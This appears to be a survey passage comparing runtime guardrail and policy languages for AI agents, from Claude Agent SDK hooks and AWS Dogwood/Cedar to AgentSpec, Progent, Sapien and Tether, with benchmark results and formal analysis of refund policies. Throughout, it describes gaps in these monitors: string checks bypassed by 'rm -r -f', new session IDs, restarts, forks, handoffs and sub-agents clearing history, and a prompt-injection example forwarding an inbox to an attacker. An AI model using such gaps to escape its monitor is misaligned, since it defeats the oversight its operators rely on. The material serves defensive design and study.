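Language models have reduced the effort this takes, because they can write the proofs, and a proof assistant can check them so that nobody has to trust the model. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus, a tool for Rust, and 27% in the proof assistant Lean. Models have improved a great deal since then. A Polymer policy is harder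 than a typical benchmark task in one respect, because it calls Java libraries whose behaviour someone would first have to specify. But the effort of producing a proof no longer seems a strong reason to avoid policy code.

The proof still needs a specification. For the spam component of Polymer's email policy, the specification might be that the client never receives the subject of a flagged message without the label "SPAM:". A model could write the code and prove that it meets this specification, and the policy's owner would only have to read the specification. The proof would not cover anything the owner forgot to specify, such as whether the rest of the subject line stays intact. If the model wrote the specification too, it might write one that is easy to prove but too weak to be useful, so a person would have to check it as carefully as any other policy.

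For a simple prohibition, such a specification is already a declarative policy, and a tool could generate the monitor from it without handwritten code. Handwritten code is still necessary where the monitor also has to label messages or ask the user questions, but proofs that take little effort make it practical to verify that code against a separate declarative rule.

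## Agent guardrails written as code and as rules

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as functions that read a file or send an email. The model proposes a call, the software around it runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then proposes its next call. Each tool call, with its arguments, is an event, and the calls in one session make up the trace. A monitor in the surrounding software can check each call against rules, which developers call guardrails, before the tool runs.

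*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which presents a monitor called FORGE, traces its approach back to security automata and inlined reference monitors, but puts the checks where the agent calls a tool instead of inside a binary. No rewriter is needed, because every tool call already passes through the software that connects the model to its tools. The untrusted program is now a model, and nobody can predict its next call from its code. An attacker can also redirect it by hiding instructions in an email or web page it reads (prompt injection).

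In the agent version of the running example, the policy is that an agent may not send any messages after it has read a confidential file. To keep the code short, we assume that the agent can read confidential files only with the `read_confidential` tool and send messages only with the `send_email` tool.

### The policy as a hook

The Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, lets a developer register a function called a hook that runs before a tool call. Anthropic illustrates this with a Python hook that refuses any change to a file named `.env`. A hook for the example policy can have the same layout:

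```
has_read = set()   # IDs of sessions that have read a confidential file

async def no_send_after_read(input_data, tool_use_id, context):
    session = input_data["session_id"]
    tool = input_data["tool_name"]

    if tool == "read_confidential":
        has_read.add(session)

    if tool == "send_email" and session in has_read:
        return {"hookSpecificOutput": {
            "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
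            "permissionDecision": "deny",
            "permissionDecisionReason": "Confidential file already read",
        }}
    return {}
```

When the agent reads a confidential file, the hook stores the session's ID and returns an empty object, so the read goes ahead. When the agent then tries to send a message, the hook finds the ID and denies the call. The model receives the reason and can continue with the rest of its task.

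This is the PSLang policy with a set of session IDs instead of a boolean. Like `accept` in Polymer, it also counts reads that fail. According to Anthropic, a `PostToolUse` hook runs immediately after a tool completes successfully, so it would not count failed reads.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can also run a hook as a separate script. It starts the script again for each matching call, so a variable in the script would be lost between the read and the send. The script has to keep its record in a file, which an agent that can run shell commands may be able to delete. In SASI, Java's type safety prevented the program from accessing the monitor's variables, but a file on the agent's disk has similar protection only if someone sets its permissions carefully.

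Hooks that inspect shell commands also need rules that cover every way to write a command they should block. Anthropic's example script denies any command containing `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. The script would allow `rm -r -f`, which does the same thing but does not contain that text.

#### Restarts and sub-agents

The set `has_read` lasts only as long as the program that runs the agent. If the program crashes and then resumes the saved conversation, the set is empty, but the confidential text is still in the conversation, and the agent is now allowed to send it. Storing the set on disk fixes this only if the resumed session keeps its ID. If a developer forks a session, so that two copies continue from the same point, a copy with a new ID starts with an empty set even though its conversation still contains the confidential text.

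*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) gives this problem to the monitor. After such a change to a session, a checker computes which executions are still safe, and the runtime turns them into a finite automaton that it consults before each tool call. The runtime switches to the new automaton in a single step, so each overlapping tool call comes either before or after the switch.

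Many agents also delegate work to sub-agents, which have their own conversations and report back. Claude Code runs hooks for sub-agents too and passes an extra field that identifies the sub-agent. The hook above ignores this field and groups calls by session, so if a sub-agent reads a confidential file, no agent in that session can send anything afterwards. Grouping calls by sub-agent would be less disruptive, but a sub-agent could then read the file and report its contents to the main agent, which could send them because it hasn't read the file itself. ConSpec offers the same choice between `Session` and `Global`, and switching takes a one-word change to the policy, whereas in the hook the choice depends on which field the code uses to group calls.

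The OpenAI Agents SDK attaches checks called tool guardrails to individual tools. An input guardrail runs before the tool and can reject the call with a message or stop the run, and an output guardrail runs after the tool. For the example policy, an output guardrail on `read_confidential` would set a flag and an input guardrail on `send_email` would check it. The developer has to decide where to store the flag.

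According to OpenAI's documentation for the JavaScript version, these guardrails don't apply to handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another, or to the built-in tools for running shell commands, controlling a computer and editing files. Developers also can't attach a tool guardrail directly to an agent that another agent uses as a tool. An agent can read the file and hand the conversation to a second agent, which can email the file if its own copy of `send_email` lacks the guardrail.

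For decisions that require judgement, Anthropic also offers hooks in which a Claude model, rather than ordinary code, evaluates the condition. The policy is written as an instruction in English, and even someone who knows exactly what the agent did cannot be certain what the model will decide.

### The policy as a rule over the session's history

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a rule language, Dogwood, that extends the authorisation language Cedar with conditions on earlier events. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* contains enough examples to write the policy in the same style:

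```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Office___send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:..."
) when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"Office___read_confidential"::request{
      eventResource: resource
    }
};
```

The first part names the call that the rule forbids. The condition `formerly within 24h` is true if a matching event occurred earlier in the session and within the last 24 hours. Dogwood denies every call by default, so the author must also add a `permit` rule for each of the two tools.

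The policy engine records events as they happen, and this log is the security state, so the policy author does not declare a variable or write code to update one. The log contains a `request` event for each call that the engine authorises, and a `response` event if the tool then returns successfully. A rule that matches on `response` would ignore failed reads, but AWS notes that the engine records a response shortly after the call completes, so an agent might get its message through by sending it before the response is recorded.

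The log is outside the agent's program, so it survives a crash, but it still applies afterwards only if the caller supplies the same session ID. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that a new session starts with an empty history, so a caller can escape a limit on the number of calls by choosing a new ID. This also defeats the rule about confidential files, because a new ID clears the engine's log but not the agent's conversation.

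An administrator can cause this by accident, because adding or changing any temporal policy makes the engine end all open sessions, whose histories no longer match the rules. An agent that has read a confidential file then receives an error, starts a new session as AWS advises, and can send the file's contents. The rule also stops blocking the agent after 24 hours, because no condition can look back further than that. An agent that reads the file on Monday morning can send its contents on Tuesday afternoon, even within the same session.

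The engine can connect a sub-agent's calls to the session only if each request carries a token. Amazon's own components forward the token automatically within one account and region. Any other component in the chain, such as a company's own servers, needs extra code to forward it.

Dogwood's short rules are more expressive than they look because they can check the log. No register automaton can enforce a ban on connecting to the same host twice, but Dogwood can do it with one condition that forbids a connection if an earlier `response` event has the same host in its input. Like SPoX, Dogwood therefore combines a declarative notation with memory that grows during the session, although only for 24 hours.

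InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS has published Dogwood's interpreter for experiments, not for production. Anyone who runs it has to maintain the log, ensuring that timestamps are trustworthy, nobody can forge events, the history is stored durably, and one customer's history never reaches another. They also need rules for how long to keep the log, because records of tool calls often contain sensitive data.

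### AgentSpec: a rule with Python inside

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a rule language for several kinds of agent. A rule has a trigger, which names an event, a list of predicates to check, and a response. If the event occurs and all the predicates are true, the monitor carries out the response. The example policy would be:

```
rule @no_send_after_read
trigger send_email
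check has_read_confidential
enforce stop
end
```

The five lines look declarative, but they do not define `has_read_confidential`. Predicates in AgentSpec are Python functions that receive the user's request and the trajectory, which is the record of the session so far. The developer, or a language model, has to write something like this:

```
def has_read_confidential(user_input, trajectory):
    return any(step.tool == "read_confidential" for step in trajectory)
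```

The rule's logic is in this function, which can contain loops, call other programs or never return, so only AgentSpec's outer syntax is declarative. SAL had the same weakness when its predicates called platform functions, but a SAL policy listed its states. In AgentSpec, the memory is also hidden in the Python, because the function has to search the trajectory for whatever it needs. The rule works after a restart if the software restores the trajectory, but it misses a read by a sub-agent that has a separate trajectory.

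The response is to stop the agent, ask the user, run a specified action, or have the language model examine its own plan and choose a better action. In the last case, the rule determines when the monitor intervenes but not what the agent does next.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent, the first of which writes and runs code. They gave this agent 750 risky requests in 25 categories from the RedCode-Exec benchmark, and wrote 25 rules by hand from descriptions of the risks. Their results add up to 422 cases in which the agent tried to run Python, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories, the agent's code lacked the flaw that the request asked for, so there was nothing to flag. Without these categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The results varied by category, and the rules caught only 3 of 25 programs in the side-channel vulnerability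 category. On inspection, Wang and colleagues judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.

The second agent controls a household robot. Without rules, it completed up to 79% of hazardous tasks, such as dropping breakable objects, depending on the category. With 12 rules it completed none, while its success on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. One rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that should stay dry, covered 96 of the 250 hazardous tasks. The third agent drives a car, and it obeyed the traffic rules in all eight test scenarios. Checking the predicates took one to three milliseconds, while a typical task took the robot or the code agent about 10 to 25 seconds.

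These numbers are good evidence that people can express such rules in AgentSpec. They are weaker evidence of protection against new risks, because the rules were written for the risks in the tests. They also reflect the quality of the Python predicates more than the rule language. For example, the pouring rule works because its predicate lists the objects that are allowed to get wet, and the rule would stop an agent from watering a plant missing from that list.

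### Progent: rules without memory

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments. The rules contain no code, but their conditions can compare numbers and strings, match a regular expression, test whether a value is in a list, and combine these tests with "and", "or" and "not". Rules that forbid a call take priority over those that allow it, and the monitor blocks any call that no rule allows. Each rule also specifies whether the monitor responds to a blocked call by ending the session, asking the user or returning a message to the model.

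A Progent rule can refer only to the current call. It can allow `send_email` when the recipient is `alice`, but it cannot test whether the agent has read a confidential file. Progent accounts for earlier events by replacing the whole policy during the session. After a tool call, a language model may propose a new policy based on the result. Progent adopts the new policy automatically if it allows nothing that the old one forbade. Otherwise, someone has to approve it.

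In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only the search for that email. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the second policy adds tools for reading emails and posting to Slack, which requires approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the third policy allows posts only to that name. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to `eve@evil.com`. The policy has no rule that allows `send_email`, so the monitor blocks the attempt.

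For the policy on confidential files, the security state would be the policy currently in force. The first policy allows both tools. After the agent reads the file, the language model should propose a policy without `send_email`, which Progent would adopt at once because it only removes a permission. If the model proposes no change, the agent can still send. Progent guarantees that permissions never grow without approval, but it relies on a language model to identify when they should shrink, so the rules are declarative but the transitions between them are not. The agent also regains permission to send if it starts again from the user's original request, because this restores the first policy.

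Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents that handle banking, travel, email and Slack. GPT-4o acted as the agent and also wrote the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of their tasks as they did without it. In these tests, Progent automatically approved every request for more permissions, which is the least cautious setting. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

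Without any updates, the first policy reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Most of the protection therefore came from stateless rules, partly because attacks in this benchmark often need a tool or recipient unrelated to the user's task.

Shi and colleagues also tried a system with one coordinator and six specialised sub-agents. They applied a single policy to the whole system because all the agents worked for the same user. This policy stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Progent can instead give each sub-agent its own policy, which suits agents that belong to different people.

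### Sapien: an automaton whose guards are code

By 2026, several groups had returned to automata and temporal logic. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, write policies as regular expressions over tool calls. For an agent with only the two tools, the example policy is

```
send_email* . read_confidential*
```

which is the JavaMOP pattern with a dot for "followed by". Normally a language model writes a new Sapien policy for each task from the user's request, without seeing any emails or web pages that might contain an attack.

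Sapien compiles the expression into a nondeterministic finite automaton and adds variables that store the results of earlier calls. Suppose a user asks an agent to forward an invoice from Acme and to reply to a question from Bob. Each job begins with a search of the inbox, and the policy allows the agent to interleave them. The monitor then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent searches for "Bob". The search could belong to either job, so the monitor keeps both possibilities, each with its own automaton state and stored results.
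2. The agent searches for "Acme". Both possibilities now include two finished searches, but with the results assigned to opposite jobs.
3. The agent asks to forward message 9. A predicate checks whether the message is an Acme invoice from the search results assigned to that job. This is true for only one possibility, so the monitor allows the call and discards the other.

Schneider's automata keep a set of current states for the same reason. Sapien's predicates, however, are Python functions. Tiffany and colleagues note that notations meant for static analysis allow only simple equality tests, and that Sapien doesn't need this restriction because it evaluates predicates only at run time. Sapien also allows loops, which ConSpec's designers excluded to make matching possible, because Sapien's designers only wanted a monitor. A predicate may even call a language model, for example to check whether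 an email faithfully summarises a document.

Even so, a reader who ignores the Python learns more from a Sapien policy than from an AgentSpec rule. In Sapien, a call must match the regular expression and also satisfy the predicates, so the expression alone sets an upper limit on what the policy allows. No predicate added to the expression above could let a send follow a read. In AgentSpec, a rule takes effect only if its predicates are true, so a predicate that wrongly returns "false" disables the rule. The one exception in Sapien is a policy with a hole that a language model fills in during the session, for example after the agent has fetched a to-do list. Until then, the expression sets no limit on what the hole will allow.

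Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent and asked whether the policy allows any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. This is a much harder test than planting instructions and counting how often the agent follows them, so their results are not comparable with Progent's.

| | AgentDojo | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 97 short ones | 108 long ones |
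| Attacks | 949 | 212 |
| Blocked by a list of allowed tools | 83–87% | 32% |
| Blocked by Sapien | 93–95% | 65% |

The AgentDojo ranges cover four models, and the Toolathlon figures come from Gemini 3.8 Flash. The attacks on Toolathlon use tools that the task needs, so a list of allowed tools stops few of them. Sapien stops twice as many, partly because it has memory and partly because it restricts arguments, which Progent can do without memory.

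Agents completed almost as many tasks with Sapien as without it. They completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks on AgentDojo, and the difference on Toolathlon was within 4%. An average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien instead of 548, mostly because a language model took 148 seconds to write the policy. Checks without a language model took less than a millisecond each.

### Tether: labels on files

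Every policy so far assumes that the monitor can determine what a tool call does. Many agents can run shell commands, and a single command may read files and use the network in ways that its text doesn't show. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive file over it, and then uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but the monitor should allow only the first.

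Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records the command's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. From these it infers a sequence of abstract actions, such as `read`, `copy` and `uploadNet`, which are the events in the policy. Tether holds back network requests until the policy allows them. If the policy allows everything the command did, Tether makes the changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them.

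The security state has three parts: a label for each file, a label for the agent's own context, and the agent's privilege level. In a simplified version with only the labels Public and Sensitive, the example policy needs two rules:

```
rule no_send : on sendNet(dest)
  if Taint ⊑ Public
  then allow else deny "sensitive context"

rule no_upload : on uploadNet(src, dest)
  if Taint ⊔ σ[src, content] ⊑ Public
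  then allow else deny "sensitive file"
```

`Taint` is the label of the agent's context and σ[src, content] is the label of the file. The symbol ⊑ means "is no more sensitive than", and ⊔ takes the more sensitive of two labels. When the agent reads a sensitive file, its context becomes Sensitive and stays that way, so both rules block everything it tries to send. When it copies the file without reading it, its context stays Public, but the copy becomes Sensitive. The agent can still send other messages, but it can't upload the copy or any further copies made from it.

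The policy author does not write this bookkeeping, because Tether's definition fixes how each action changes the labels. Conditions can only compare labels and test whether a file or address is in a given set, so they contain no hidden code. As in SPoX, memory use grows with the number of objects.

Labels on files also solve part of the problem with restarts and sub-agents. If an agent reads a sensitive file and writes a summary to `notes.txt`, the summary is labeled Sensitive too. A second agent that reads the summary cannot send it, if the monitor keeps the labels between sessions. Dogwood would need a separate condition for each step between the original file and the message, and it allows only three temporal operators in a policy. File labels do not help when a sub-agent reports directly to the main agent, so some part of the system must pass the label of the sub-agent's context along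 with the report.

Sistla and colleagues tested one policy on two benchmarks of coding agents, with a total of 344 attacks and 1,590 harmless runs. Tether blocked every attack whose actions it could trace, but it also wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. Its method makes some of these errors unavoidable, because when a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats information as having flowed between them. The attack result excludes attacks through databases and background programs, which Tether cannot follow in detail and can only block altogether. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about the flow of information, such as an agent writing subtly wrong code.

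### Which notations keep code out

Three other systems express the example policy in familiar ways. *Trident* (2026) uses automata with registers and a short list of permitted comparisons, much like ConSpec. *LEANGUARD* (2026) has temporal operators that refer to earlier events in the session, so its rule would use `ONCE` to forbid `send_email` after a confidential read. *MENTOR* (2026) uses linear temporal logic for the order of calls and separate constraints for their arguments.

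| System | Where the history is | What a condition may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Hooks and tool guardrails | Variables or files that the author chooses | Any code, or a question to a model |
| AgentSpec | The trajectory, which predicates can search | Any Python |
| Sapien | Automaton states and stored results | Any Python, or a question to a model |
| Progent | The choice of current policy | Tests on the current arguments |
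| Dogwood | A log of the session's events | Comparisons, counts and sums |
| Tether | Labels on files and on the agent's context | Comparisons of labels, membership of sets |
| Trident | Automaton states and registers | Comparisons, trust labels and named facts |
| LEANGUARD | The recorded history | Predicates written for each domain |
| MENTOR | Temporal formulas | Constraints on arguments, and labels from a model |

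The last entry shows how a language model can become part of a formal policy. Some tool results are in ordinary English, so a language model has to label them before MENTOR's formulas can refer to them. If it labels a confidential report as public, the monitor will enforce the policy as if the report were public. A Dogwood policy can also combine its temporal conditions with a filter that looks for sensitive information in a message, and the policy author has no control over how that filter decides.

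### What agent policies need

The published examples differ in how much state the monitor must store, what it must compute and how it responds. Some come from *ActPlane* (2026), which enforces rules at the operating-system level and takes its examples from real software projects.

| Policy | Memory | Computation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete no file in the data folder (*ActPlane*) | None | Match a path | Refuse |
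| Commit code only if the tests have passed since the last change (*ActPlane*) | One bit | None | Kill the process |
| Transfer money outside the family only with approval (Wang and colleagues) | None | Look up the recipient | Ask the user |
| Keep a safe distance from the car ahead (Wang and colleagues) | None | Compare distances | Change how the car drives |
| Make at most three transfers in five minutes (AWS) | Recent transfers | Count them | Refuse |
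| Transfer only to an account that the agent has looked up (AWS) | Every account looked up | Test for equality | Refuse |
| Upload no sensitive content (Sistla and colleagues) | A label for each file | Compare labels | Refuse and undo the command |
| Forward only an Acme email that the agent has read (Tiffany and colleagues) | Every email read | Run a Python check | Refuse and explain |
| Send only a faithful summary of the notes (Tiffany and colleagues) | The notes | Ask a language model | Refuse and explain |

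The designers chose most of these examples to show what their languages can do, so the table is little evidence of how common each kind is. As with the Java policies, several rules need at most one bit of memory, and the others compare the current call with a growing collection of earlier calls. Dogwood and Tether handle such collections without policy code, so needing unlimited memory is a weak reason to write a guardrail in Python.

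Computed conditions are a stronger reason to use code. Whether a recipient belongs to the family or a message is an invoice depends on data and formats that no designer of a rule language can foresee. The code can still be small, because a tool could return a field such as `is_invoice` for the rule to test. Someone would still have to trust the code that fills in the field, but the rule about what the agent may do with invoices would remain readable.

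Few of the policies need an elaborate response. The most useful response is to tell the model why the monitor refused, because a model, unlike a Java program, can read the reason and try something else. On Toolathlon, agents recovered from 84% of Sapien's refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, they made an allowed call after only 31% of refusals. In most of the other cases, the monitor had blocked the one action the task required. *MENTOR* can also suggest a different call or corrected arguments, and it can prevent the model from generating a forbidden call by ruling out the words that would form it.

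The last policy in the table is the hardest to enforce in either notation. Of the attacks that Sapien failed to stop, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on the meaning of a text, such as a false statement in a report the agent was supposed to write. The calls were in the correct order and had the correct recipients and file names. Neither a Python function nor an automaton can reliably recognise a misleading summary, so a policy author who needs that check has to rely on a person or another language model.

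## Checking agent rules before they are put into force

Agent rules written without code are less expressive, but it should be possible to check them before any agent runs under them. Among the languages now used for agents, Cedar probably offers the most such checks. Amazon developed it for ordinary applications, and *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) uses a shared to-do list as its main example. A Cedar policy permits or forbids an action and specifies who performs it (the principal), on what (the resource) and under which conditions. Cedar allows a request only if at least one `permit` policy matches it and no `forbid` policy does.

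### What Cedar leaves out

Cedar has no general loops, and policy authors cannot define functions, change variables, read files or use the network. String patterns can contain only simple wildcards. Evaluation therefore always ends, and the order of the policies does not affect the result.

Cedar also does not keep a record of earlier requests. A policy can refer only to the current request, stored data about users and resources, and a `context` record that the application fills in for each request.

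A Cedar policy can fail with an error, for example by referring to a field that the request lacks. Cedar then ignores that policy, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains. Ignoring a `permit` is safe because Cedar denies anything that no policy permits, but ignoring a `forbid` is dangerous because it removes the prohibition. Cedar's validator catches most of these errors in advance by comparing each policy with a schema, which lists the possible actions and the types of their fields. It rejects a policy that uses an optional field without first checking that the field is present.

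### Comparing two refund policies

In AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a bank's customer-service agent has a tool called `issue_refund`. Suppose the bank permits refunds of up to $2,500 and wants to reduce the limit to $500. Without the prefixes that AgentCore adds to tool names, the two policies are:

```
// Current policy
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
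when { context.input.amount > 0 && context.input.amount <= 2500 };

// New policy
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 500 };
```

The new policy should only remove permissions. To check this, Cedar's symbolic compiler builds the same kind of formula as Hughes and Bultan's tool for XACML, which here describes a request that the new policy allows and the current one denies. With a for the amount, the formula is

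a ≤ 500 ∧ ¬(a > 0 ∧ a ≤ 2500).

An SMT solver can satisfy the formula with a = −40, which the analyser turns into a counterexample, a request to refund −$40. The new policy is missing a lower limit. Depending on the tool, such a refund might take $40 from the customer. AWS's own example of a $2,500 limit has no lower limit either.

If the author adds `context.input.amount > 0` to the new policy, the formula becomes

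a > 0 ∧ a ≤ 500 ∧ (a ≤ 0 ∨ a > 2500),

which has no solution. The new policy is then at least as strict as the current one for every possible refund, including ones that nobody thought to test.

The real formulas also represent errors. Suppose an author permits all refunds and then forbids large ones with the condition `context.input.amount * 100 > 250000`, which converts dollars to cents. Cedar uses 64-bit integers, so for an amount of 10¹⁷ the multiplication overflows and causes an error. Cedar then ignores the `forbid` and allows the refund. The validator does not rule out overflow, but the solver can find this request because the symbolic compiler includes errors in the formulas.

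Groups are harder to translate. A Cedar policy can test whether a user belongs to a team, and teams can belong to other teams, but no team can belong to itself, even indirectly. Without this constraint, the solver might report an impossible counterexample in which teams A and B belong to each other. Stating the constraint for all teams would require a quantifier ("for every team"), which would make the problem undecidable. Cedar's compiler instead states it only for the teams that the policies can refer to. This works because Cedar policies have no general loops, so each policy can refer to only a fixed number of teams.

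The analyser's answer also depends on the schema. Cutler and colleagues replace two policies for separate actions with a single policy that lists both, and the analyser confirms that the two versions are equivalent. If someone adds an action to the schema as a member of one of the listed actions, the single policy covers it but the original two do not. An agent's owner should therefore repeat the analysis whenever the agent gets a new tool.

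### Proofs about the analyser

An analyser can be wrong too. It is *sound* if it never misses a real counterexample, and *complete* if every counterexample it reports is real. Cutler and colleagues proved both for Cedar's translation in 2024, but only on paper. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, presents machine-checked proofs in Lean for the whole Cedar language, and uses them to verify five analyses:

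| Analysis | Example of its use |
|---|---|
| The policies deny every request | Find a `permit` that can never apply |
| The policies allow every request | Find a condition that excludes nothing |
| One set allows everything that another allows | Check that a new limit only removes permissions |
| Two sets allow the same requests | Check that a tidier version changes nothing |
| No request satisfies both sets | Check that two roles have no permissions in common |

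The proofs took 505 hours and nearly 22,000 lines of Lean, about ten times as long as the code they verify. Once they were done, Torlak wrote and verified all five analyses in one working day. Writing the proofs also exposed subtle bugs in how the compiler simplifies formulas and handles errors.

Users still have to trust the SMT solver. They also have to trust the version that runs in Amazon's service, which engineers rewrote in Rust and test every day against the Lean version on random inputs. These tests are useful, but the proof does not cover the Rust code.

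Torlak ran a demonstration tool on all eight of the example applications that Cedar's developers had published. The tool typically generated and solved a query in less than 60 milliseconds. In three applications it found policies that were redundant or that another policy unintentionally overshadowed. Experts wrote these examples, so ordinary policies probably contain more such mistakes. But the largest application had only 15 policies, so the timings are weak evidence of how fast the tool would be for a company with thousands.

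### Cedar policies for agents

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is Amazon's platform for running agents. Its policy feature became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway intercepts each tool call, and a policy engine outside the agent's code evaluates it. AWS argues that this approach scales only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour, and chose Cedar for that reason.

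An owner can first run the policies in a mode that logs their decisions without enforcing them. The log shows how the policies treat calls the agent has made, but a refund of −$40 might not appear in it until an attacker tries one.

Amazon is extending this kind of analysis to people who do not write Cedar. Its Greenlight service, in preview since December 2026, turns a company's procedures into rules for its agents (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*). Greenlight uses automated reasoning to look for gaps and conflicts, including combinations of permissions that allow something unintended. It also blocks tool calls that break the rules (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*).

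NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for OpenShell, its sandbox for agents. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) lists the ability to compare policies as one of the reasons, although OpenShell does not yet have its own prover. The evidence for analysing agent policies therefore comes mostly from document sharing, to-do lists and similar applications. These results should carry over to rules about single tool calls, which have the same form as the rules in those applications, but they do not show whether analysis works for rules that depend on what the agent did earlier.

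### Rego

Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine, has a declarative language too, called Rego. It is based on Datalog, in which a program consists of logical rules that derive new facts from given ones. A Rego policy does not describe an automaton. It defines which conclusions follow from a request and some stored data, and the new refund limit might look like this:

```
allow = true {
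    input.tool == "issue_refund"
    input.amount > 0
    input.amount <= 500
}
```

This rule is as easy to analyse as its Cedar counterpart. But Rego authors can also search data in complicated ways, and must define for themselves what `allow` and `deny` mean and which takes priority. Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, consider this freedom "a blessing but also a curse". They expect an analyser for Rego to be difficult to build, because no algorithm can decide whether two Datalog programs are equivalent.

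Equivalence of Rego policies is undecidable because Rego has negation and can quantify over data. The standard undecidability proof for Datalog does not apply, since it needs recursive rules, which OPA rejects. As with policy code, a tool could still analyse many real Rego policies, but authors could not know in advance which ones.

Cedar was also 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego in tests by Cutler and colleagues. The difference matters for a busy web service, but hardly for an agent, which often takes seconds to choose its next call. In the document-sharing test, the median Rego decision took less than a millisecond even with the largest data set.

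### Rules that need the history

In Cedar, the rule against sending after a confidential read becomes:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when { context.has_read };
```

The analyser can prove that Cedar never allows a send when `has_read` is true. It cannot determine whether `has_read` is true after every confidential read, because other software sets that field. That software is part of the trusted computing base and can fail in the same ways as a Python hook, by losing the record after a crash or missing a sub-agent's read. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) names Cedar's lack of memory as a limitation for agents and leaves policies that refer to an agent's trajectory for future work.

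Dogwood moves the tracking of past events into the policy engine. According to InfoQ, the engine translates each temporal condition into a field of the `context` record, fills in the field from its event log, and then uses Cedar to make the decision. However, Cedar's analysis tools do not support temporal conditions, which AWS gives as its reason for making Dogwood a separate language instead of adding history to Cedar.

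A tool could recover part of the analysis by treating each temporal condition as an unknown that may be true or false. Suppose one policy permits a transfer if the agent verified the customer's identity in the last 5 minutes, and another permits it if the agent did so in the last 15. Call these conditions v₅ and v₁₅. The 5-minute policy is clearly stricter, but a solver that looks for a counterexample gets the formula

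v₅ ∧ ¬v₁₅

and satisfies it with v₅ true and v₁₅ false. This is a false alarm, because no log could produce these values. Adding the fact v₅ ⇒ v₁₅ removes it, but a person or a further tool has to supply such facts. The method never misses a real counterexample, because it considers every combination of values that a log could produce, along with some that it couldn't.

False alarms of this kind disappear if the policy itself specifies how its memory changes, as in ConSpec. A solver could then verify that `has_read` stays true after any confidential read, which is the invariant from the proof about the Polymer policy. Together with the `forbid`, this invariant proves the rule about confidential files for traces of any length. The checker for forked and restored agent sessions also analyses history in advance. Such work is at an early stage for Cedar itself. Raman offers only a preview of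 temporal policies for OpenShell.

### Rules drafted by language models

Most companies already have their rules in English, and a language model can translate them. AWS's authoring tool for Dogwood works in four steps:

1. It splits the document into single rules.
2. It sets aside rules that Dogwood cannot express.
3. It translates the others, using a schema generated from the agent's list of tools.
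4. It checks each policy with a validator, and returns any errors to the model for another attempt.

The second step matters because a model might otherwise turn a rule that the policy language cannot express into a valid policy that enforces something else. AWS's examples of such rules include "act in the customer's best financial interest", which is not a condition on any tool call, and a ban on wire transfers on bank holidays, since Dogwood has no holiday calendar. The tool should also set aside a rule that limits a customer to ten transfers a day across all sessions, because Dogwood's history covers only one session.

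Some of the remaining rules are ambiguous. "No more than three transfers per hour" could mean three for each caller or three for each account. A cap on the amount "transferred" could count all requested transfers or only completed ones. In an AWS example retold by InfoQ, an agent requests three $2,000 transfers at the same moment under a $5,000 cap. A policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet, while one that adds up requested transfers denies the third. A validator accepts both policies, which differ by only one word.

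AWS gives no error rate for this tool, but *AutoCedar* (2026) measures how often models translate rules into Cedar correctly. Its system first calculates a formal target from human-reviewed material and links each part to its source sentence. A model then writes a policy, and Cedar's validator and symbolic compiler compare it with the target. If the policy fails, the model receives the counterexample and tries again. The target stays fixed, so the model cannot pass the check by weakening the target.

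| Test | Direct drafting | AutoCedar |
|---|---|---|
| Policies equivalent to a reference policy (200 cases) | 66.0% | 89.0% |
| Requests that the drafted schema can express | 80.1% | 85.4% |
| Correct decisions on those requests | 43.1% | 99.3% |

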